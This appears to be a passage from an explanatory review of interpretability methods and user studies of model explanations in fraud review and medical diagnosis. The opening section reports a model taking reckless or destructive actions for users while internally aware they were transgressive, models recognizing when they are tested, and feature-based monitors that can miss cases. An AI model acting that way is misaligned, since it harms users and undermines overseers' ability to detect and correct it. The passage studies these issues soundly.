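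Developers already use these tools on models they release and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included a long section on the model's internals. Anthropic did the same in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted because of the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through that model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card. The features had descriptions such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic also used features linked to deception, cheating and awareness of being tested to monitor samples of the model's behavior in training, according to a companion summary, *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*.

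This kind of monitoring needs only modest accuracy if a person then reads the transcripts it flags, because a false alarm only wastes some reading time. Missed cases are a bigger problem, since someone who reads only the flagged transcripts would never find them.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". To support such a claim, a tool has to distinguish a model's awareness that it is doing wrong from its representation of wrongdoing as a topic. A feature described as "security bypass" could be active just because the model is writing code that bypasses security. One check would be to have the model take the same action with and without clear permission, and see whether the feature's activity changes.

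Experiments that alter a model's internals provide stronger evidence than descriptions alone. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized it was being tested, then measured how its behavior changed. Such an experiment can show that a feature affects behavior, but it still needs a comparison with other internal changes of similar size. Steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the feature's description, as the false confessions in AuditBench suggest.

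Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a newer tool with a weakness similar to that of SAEs. One network translates activations into a paragraph of English, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the paragraph. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a paragraph that helps the second network can score well even if parts of it are false.

The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that an interpretability tool found signs of a model recognizing a test on 26% of coding benchmark problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The difference suggests the tool responds to something real. But benchmark problems also differ from most conversations in topic and format, so a fairer comparison would use real coding requests that closely resemble the benchmark.

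Several of AuditBench's authors work at Anthropic, but it tested public SAEs on an older open model, so it cannot show how accurate Anthropic's own tools are. Its poor results for SAEs may not apply to Mythos, and good results would not have shown that the tools work on Mythos either. Validating them for a system card would require planting behaviors in a model of similar size and using unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

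### Should scientific work have to be useful?

Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research aimed mainly at scientific understanding from their criticism. Finding the circuit for a grammatical task can teach researchers how networks compute, even if it never helps them detect a deceptive model. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give only a small advantage in probing, so a failure to beat a linear probe does not prove that SAE features are unreal.

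Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious safety problems, they should make something new possible today. This does not strictly follow, because an immature method may improve, but it is a reasonable rule for deciding where a safety team should spend its time.

Scientific claims need different tests. If SAE features are the concepts a model really uses, an SAE should recover known features from artificial data, but most of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested did not. Repeated training should also find the same features, but Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different ones.

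## Experiments with fraud analysts

When a customer pays an online retailer by card, a model often estimates the risk of fraud, and analysts decide the uncertain cases. This task suits research on explanations because the records eventually show which payments were fraudulent, so researchers can check every decision. Three studies published between 2021 and 2026 used it to test feature attributions. Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud detection company, contributed to all three.

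The first two studies involved the same retailer and the same three professional analysts but reached different conclusions, largely because their designs differed. The retailer's model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments that scored below 500 (82% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3%). Analysts reviewed most of the rest, using details such as the addresses, items, device and card history.

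### An apparent gain in accuracy

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first study, which had three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the payment data. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The team chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

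| Shown to the analysts | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

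Explanations appeared to raise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points over the score alone. Jesus and colleagues report that this gain was not statistically significant, although later papers describe it as significant. They had chosen the sample size to detect differences of about 15 points. The analysts did best with no help from the model, and their accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when they had only the score, which is the main reason the gain from explanations looks large.

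That last result depends on the first study's artificial fraud rate. Half of its payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the second study, which kept the natural rate. If the analysts in the first study had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate payments at a 15% fraud rate, they would have been most accurate with explanations, at about 78% to 80%, compared with 77% with the data alone and 72% with the score. In the first study they declined only about a fifth to a quarter of the payments, perhaps because most payments they see in their job are legitimate.

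The analysts liked LIME least. It used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features. On average, the two methods shared less than a quarter of the features they listed for the same payment.

### Measuring the money lost

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (a 2022 preprint, published in 2024), repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They made five main changes:

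- They kept the natural fraud rate of 15%.
- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The team assumed that the colleague would decide correctly but added a time penalty.
- Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.
- Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments, none of which the analysts had seen before.
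- The main outcome was money instead of accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this job. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud. Accuracy also counts a $20 mistake the same as a $2,000 one. The team therefore introduced percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue that a retailer loses through wrong decisions:

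PDR = 1 − realized revenue / possible revenue

= [(β + δλ) · D + α · F] / [(1 + λ) · L].

Here L is the total value of the legitimate payments, D is the value of the legitimate payments that the analyst declined, and F is the value of the frauds that the analyst approved. The other symbols describe the business:

- λ is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current one.
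- β is the chance that declining a legitimate payment loses the sale. The customer may instead pay another way.
- δ is the chance that it loses the customer's future purchases.
- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of its value. The retailer loses the item, refunds the cardholder and pays a surcharge, and lax checks may attract more fraud.

Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and α = 3, and an analyst reviews two legitimate orders, for $400 and $100, and a fraudulent order for $50. The possible revenue is 2 × $500 = $1,000. Declining a legitimate order loses 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 times its value.

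| The analyst's only mistake | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the $400 order | 67% | 0.7 × $400 = $280 | 28% |
| Declines the $100 order | 67% | 0.7 × $100 = $70 | 7% |
| Approves the $50 fraud | 67% | 3 × $50 = $150 | 15% |

All three mistakes give the same accuracy, but the costliest loses four times as much as the cheapest.

With this measure, the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared:

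| Shown to the analysts | PDR (lower is better) | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
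| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

None of the three methods lowered PDR below the level the analysts reached with either the score alone or random features. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst PDR, so it would have ranked first in a study that measured only accuracy.

The analysts also took longer with explanations than with the score alone. Practice cannot account for this, because the explanations came last and practice should have made the analysts faster. Practice may account for some of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save, since the analysts always completed the stage without the score first. They escalated slightly more payments with real explanations than with the score alone, so there was no sign that explanations made them more decisive.

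### No effect, or too few payments?

A study can fail to find a benefit because there is none or because the benefit is too small for the study to detect. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the analysts' decisions and reported 90% confidence intervals for PDR of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP.

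If the two conditions are treated as independent, the true effect of SHAP could be anywhere from lowering PDR by about 2.4 percentage points to raising it by about 3.4. A 2.4-point reduction would save roughly a quarter of the lost revenue, which would be valuable to a large retailer. The experiment therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a valuable one. Using PDR also makes the estimate less precise because a few expensive orders can dominate the total, so researchers need more payments than they would to measure accuracy.

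The study did not show that three popular explanation methods had incremental value for these analysts. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who took part in the study, go further than this evidence allows in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, where they conclude, partly from its results, that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making".

Martin and colleagues also tested the explanations without people. They trained models to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen, with and without explanations, using 1,000 payments for training and 500 for testing. If the explanations made fraud easier to recognize, the models that received them should have done better. PDR was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME, compared with 9.7% without explanations. The intervals overlapped, so the team found no reliable difference, but this test, like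 the original experiment, had too few payments.

Such simulations could help researchers choose which methods to test on analysts, whose time is scarce. They cannot replace the analysts, because a simulated user reads every feature equally thoroughly, while an analyst may be in a hurry or know something that isn't in the data.

### How Shapley values handle a missing feature

The most recent of the three studies, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether a different version of SHAP would do better. The Shapley value that SHAP estimates for feature i is

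φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where d is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orders of adding the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's average output when i joins them.

Suppose a fraud model has two features, the amount and the delivery address. Its average output is 0.10 given neither, 0.30 given only the amount, 0.20 given only the address and 0.70 given both. The amount adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The address adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages to 0.25. The two values sum to 0.60, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.70.

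The difficulty is that most models cannot leave an input blank. To calculate the output "when it knows only the address", the software has to put something in place of the amount, and the choice affects the explanation. An order for $900 looks extreme next to an order for $0 but may look ordinary next to other orders for laptops. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways to fill the gap:

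| Variant | What replaces a missing feature |
|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average |
| Uniform | A random value from a fixed range, with every value equally likely |
| Marginal | Values from a random real case, with all the missing features taken from the same case |
| Joint-marginal | Real values drawn separately for each missing feature |
| Conditional | Values from real cases that resemble this one on the known features |
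| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gives a chosen model output |
| Filtered conditional | Values from real cases whose model output falls in a chosen range |

The marginal and joint-marginal variants can produce impossible combinations of feature values, such as a pregnant man. The conditional variant avoids most of these, but it can assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model uses.

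### More confidence, but no more accuracy

In the experiment, 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets: private card payments from a real fraud system, two credit datasets (German Credit and HELOC), a newer version of the Adult income data, and a dataset on health risks in pregnancy. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short automatic reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Every participant saw several variants of the explanation in random order, without knowing which was which, and some cases with no explanation.

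The team reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 80% gives odds of 4. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is no explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average across participants' ratings of all explanations. The figures after ± are standard errors.

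| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |
| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
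| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 0.68 ± 0.08 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy, but the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline variants clearly raised confidence. For the conditional variant, the 95% interval for the effect on confidence is about 1.2 to 2.0, above the no-effect value of 1.

The third study's interval for accuracy is wide, at about 0.7 to 1.4. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 73% to 85%. So although the study had more participants and reviews than the earlier ones, its results still do not rule out a useful gain. Its 3,735 reviews were split across nine conditions, with only about 400 in each.

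Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence with unchanged accuracy poses a severe risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but they did not show automation bias directly, which would require finding that people followed wrong predictions more often when they had an explanation. Participants did make far more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have followed the model too readily, or the cases that misled the model may also have been hard for people.

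Another concern about the confidence results is that the two variants which raised confidence most, the conditional and the counterfactual, were also the least accurately approximated. The team trained neural networks to approximate the Shapley values so that every variant could be produced equally fast. For most variants, the network picked the same top feature as a slower, more exact calculation at least 80% of the time. The figure was 63% for the conditional variant and 53% for the counterfactual variant.

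### Computed scores did not predict clarity or confidence

The team also calculated standard scores for each explanation, including deletion and insertion scores, and checked whether they predicted how people would rate it. None of the scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence. People were less confident when an explanation attributed the model's output mostly to fewer features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

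The zero baseline had the best deletion score of the eight variants and the worst clarity rating. The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score, and participants found it confusing too. The joint-marginal variant was the clearest, but its insertion score tied for the lowest.

Deletion and insertion scores may still be useful as tests of faithfulness, but the finding is evidence against using them to predict what users will think of an explanation. It is still unclear whether the scores predict better decisions, because no variant changed accuracy enough to test for a relationship.

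### Few analysts and one retailer

The first two studies provide little evidence about fraud analysts in general. With only three analysts, the researchers had to randomly assign payments, rather than analysts, to the conditions. More payments would give a more precise estimate for those three but would not show how other analysts would react. Both studies also used one retailer's payments from late 2019, and fraudsters change their methods.

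The third study had more participants, but only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, and most participants reported no knowledge of the field their cases came from. The professionals were no more accurate than the others (odds ratio 0.94 ± 0.17). This is mildly reassuring, though it is unclear why fraud analysts would be better at judging pregnancies. The participants also knew more about machine learning than most users would, as 25 of the 37 were familiar with Shapley values.

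All three studies used tabular data, in which each feature has a name and a value that an analyst can check, so the results may not carry over to heatmaps or highlighted text. None of the studies followed people long enough to show whether they learn to use explanations better or stop reading them.

Feedzai's involvement would be more worrying if the results were favorable, since a company in this business would presumably prefer to report that explanations help its customers. Feedzai also gave the researchers access to a working fraud-detection system, real transactions and professional analysts, which academics can rarely get.

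### Two experiments on simplified tasks

Two studies with lay people help show why an explanation can be popular without being useful. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognized.

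In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, however, people were right 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people study an explanation closely when they have to predict the AI's answer, but may only glance at it when they have a decision to make. In a follow-up, they asked 11 people to think aloud as they judged the meals, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Asking users to talk through an explanation may therefore make them pay more attention to it than they would at work.

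Explanations helped overall in this study. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But only 19 people received recommendations alone, and the statistical test appears to have treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. The team reports that it repeated the experiments and found the same main effects. Even with explanations, people were about as accurate as the AI alone.

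Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed the experiment in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* with academic peer review in mind, where editors use similarity scores to match papers with suitable reviewers. They gave 271 online workers the simpler task of deciding which of three news articles a summary described. All the workers saw a model's similarity score for each article, and some also saw SHAP highlighting of the words that raised or lowered the score.

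On hard questions, where the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, people were right 46.6% of the time with the scores alone and 35.2% with SHAP. Most of the SHAP group still said the highlighting was helpful. Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the study, later described the users as "more confident", but the study measured whether people found the highlighting helpful, not how sure they were of their answers.

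SHAP may have done badly because the score it explained was no use on those questions. The highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, the same as guessing. Even a faithful explanation of a bad score can draw attention to the wrong words. In one example about a volcano in Chile, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels, and SHAP did not clearly highlight that detail.

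Kim and colleagues also designed highlighting to help with the task rather than to explain the model's score. For each sentence of the summary, it marked the most similar sentences in each article. The better of two versions raised accuracy on hard questions to 58.6% and cut the average time from 42 seconds to 33.

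## Experiments with clinicians

To test explanations on doctors, researchers usually use vignettes, which are short summaries of real patients' cases with scans or test results. The doctors make a diagnosis, and the researchers compare it with the correct one. As in the fraud studies, how useful an explanation appears depends on what the participants see when they don't get one.

### Three arms, with right and wrong advice

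An experiment that isolates the effect of an explanation needs at least three arms, which are groups or stages that differ in what the participants see:

1. Clinicians work alone.
2. Clinicians see the model's prediction.
3. Clinicians see the prediction and the explanation.

The effect of the AI's advice is the difference between clinicians' results when they work alone and when they see its prediction. The explanation's incremental value is any further change when they also see the explanation.

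In an influential 2018 anesthesia study, Lundberg and colleagues, who developed SHAP, tested a system that estimated the risk that a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low during surgery and listed the factors that raised or lowered the risk. Anesthesiologists predicted these episodes better with the estimates and explanations than with neither. But the system was more accurate than the doctors, so the estimates alone might have helped them just as much. The study had no arm that showed only the estimates, so nobody can tell whether the explanations contributed anything.

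Researchers also need to test wrong predictions. For a diagnosis with two options,

change in accuracy = a · R − (1 − a) · W,

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, R is the change in how often doctors follow its correct advice, and W is the change in how often they follow its wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to follow any advice. If the AI is right in 80% of the test cases, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 points, although the doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is right in every test case, accuracy rises by 5 points, and if it is right in only half, accuracy doesn't change.

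*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it cannot show whether the explanations would also have led clinicians to accept incorrect advice.

Another check is to give clinicians a false explanation, similar to the placebos in the second fraud study. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose doses alone, then with the AI's dose, then with an explanation as well. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that it paired each feature with the wrong contribution.

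### Biased models with heatmaps

The largest of these experiments tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

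Participants first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the team had deliberately biased. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed that the heatmap marked bones instead of lungs had good reason to distrust the prediction.

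The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% that participants achieved without AI, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, heatmaps increased the benefit of showing predictions by 1.5 points, but the intervals with and without them overlap so much that this is weak evidence of a real gain. With the biased models, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

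Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. This fits the best estimate, in which most of the harm remains, but the interval also includes the possibility that heatmaps recover well over half of the lost accuracy. The study does show that clinicians remained much less accurate with a biased model than with no model, even when the heatmap gave them a clue.

The participants were not radiologists, who might have found the highlighted bones more suspicious. They also saw only three patients with a biased model, whereas the researchers who exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models saw far more.

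### Marking the abnormality or showing a typical case

A 2022 experiment compared two ways of explaining an AI's diagnoses of chest X-rays. It included 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, all in the United States. Some doctors saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Each doctor read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two, chosen at random, with wrong advice.

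| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, doctors were 7.5 points more accurate with boxes. If the groups were equal in size and every reading was independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4 to 11 points. When the advice was wrong, they were 2.5 points less accurate with boxes, with a rough interval from 11 points less accurate to 6 points more accurate. There were too few cases with wrong advice to show whether boxes made automation bias worse.

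When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation. Because assignment was random, harder X-rays are an unlikely cause. The bad advice itself misled the doctors, and neither type of explanation did much to prevent this.

Doctors also spent less time on the advice when it came with boxes. They agreed with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they checked it less. The type of explanation made no clear difference to their confidence or to how useful they found the advice, so a study that only asked for their opinions would have missed the effect on accuracy.

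The experiment had no arm with the prediction alone, so it shows only that boxes worked better than typical X-rays when the advice was correct. Typical X-rays might have been worse than no explanation. Radiologists made both types of explanation by hand to imitate a high-performing AI, so the results show what good explanations might do, but not whether LIME or GradCAM could produce them.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

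*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) used a working system that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. The system looks for recognized signs, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The display names each sign and outlines the region where the system detected it.

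116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, completed three stages in the same order: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the AI's diagnosis and explanation. Each clinician saw the same 15 images at every stage, including one repeat, with at least two weeks between stages. About half the images showed melanomas and the rest showed harmless moles. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians identified correctly.

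| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% (63.8 to 68.7) | 72.3% (70.2 to 74.3) | 73.2% (71.0 to 75.3) |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% (57.0 to 69.1) | 67.9% (61.9 to 73.7) |

The AI's diagnosis accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Explanations added about 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The published test result implies a confidence interval of roughly −1 to 3 points.

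Explanations increased the clinicians' agreement with the AI by 2.4 points (0.65 to 4.2). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points, though the interval (−1.2 to 10.9) includes zero. The AI was about 81% accurate, which implies that agreement with correct advice rose by about 1.8 points. By the formula above, accuracy should then rise by 0.81 × 1.8 − 0.19 × 4.8, or about half a point. The clinicians may have followed more of the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

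The paper reports that explanations raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. But on a scale from 1 to 10, the average ratings rose by less than 4%, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The increases were statistically significant. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

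The explanations also showed the clinicians whether the system had strong evidence for at least one sign. Average trust was 6.95 with strong evidence and 6.96 without it, so the clinicians apparently did not use this information to decide when to trust the AI.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The 2.8-point gain was statistically significant, and the published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points. The gain is about one more correctly classified image for every two dermatologists.

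The team had improved the system and now showed only its highest-confidence explanation. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for each image. Any of these changes might have helped, but the intervals for the two studies overlap, so the true effect could be the same in both.

In both studies, the dermatologists saw the explanations last, after they had already seen the same images without them. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors rarely remember medical images, so recall is unlikely to have caused the gain. Practice with the task could still have contributed to it. Randomizing the order would have been an easy way to deal with this problem.

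The follow-up also tracked eye movements. When the dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 14.2 times per case without explanations and 16.7 times with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. So they looked more when there was an explanation to read, unlike the doctors who spent less time on advice with boxes.

### Written explanations from a language model

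Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which gives doctors more to check than a colored region. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist typed in diagnoses for 20 published cases with CT or MRI scans.

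| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This is one of the largest benefits of explanations in the experiments with doctors described here, but part of it may have come from better diagnoses by GPT-4, because asking it to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got one more of the 20 cases right.

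Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage remained when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong. The second analysis was a fairer test of the explanation because it excluded cases where the format had changed the diagnosis, but it used less data. A cleaner experiment would fix the diagnosis in advance and show it to one group with the reasoning and to another without it.

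Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw little or no explanation. The comparison is rough because the wrong cases differed between the groups, but it gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, radiologists gave that first diagnosis as their answer 63% to 80% of the time. Doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses, and listing the options is supposed to keep them from settling on one too early. In this experiment, the list may have made the first diagnosis look better supported than it was.

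### Trust, satisfaction and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Neither trust nor how often clinicians agree with the AI measures this. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. Higher trust may encourage doctors to adopt these systems, but it is weak evidence about whether patients would get better diagnoses.

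Doctors' opinions of explanations may also not match their behavior. In an experiment on prescribing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors in training rated the usefulness of explanations 2.2 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it 2.0. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the AI's suggestions.

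It can be hard to define what counts as following an AI's advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman et al., 2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians using AI treatment advice for sepsis. Explanations generally increased their confidence in the AI, but the clinicians often followed part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed the rest. For instance, a doctor might give the suggested fluids but hold off on a drug. A study that counts only acceptance and rejection would miss this. Scoring the decisions is also difficult because sepsis often has no single correct treatment.

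In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied only satisfaction. They showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from an operation on the pituitary gland, with the kind of outlines an AI might draw around important structures. The surgeons rated five additions to the outlines.

| Addition | What it shows | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
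|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Where the AI is more or less certain | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 |
| Nearest neighbors | Two similar training images | 3.68 |
| Heatmap | The regions that mattered most to the AI | 3.62 |

The heatmap had the lowest score, significantly below both certainty displays but not the other two additions. When the surgeons ranked the five additions, the heatmap came fourth, ahead of the nearest neighbors. They ranked neither significantly above the outlines with no addition. One surgeon complained that the heatmap focused on the most obvious boundaries and less on the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous in surgery.

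All the displays were mock-ups on a single still image, and the surgeons made no decisions with them. Their preference for certainty displays makes sense, since someone drilling near an artery needs to know how far to trust the outline. But in the melanoma study, information about certainty did not change trust, so a display can be popular without affecting how people use the advice. Khan and colleagues cite later simulator studies suggesting that certainty displays may help surgeons perform better and trust the AI when they should.

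### What the positive results have in common

The boxes on X-rays, the second melanoma system and GPT-4's reasoning all gave doctors something specific to compare with the image. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has black dots at its edge can look for the dots. A heatmap shows where to look but not which feature to check, which was Ghassemi and colleagues' objection.

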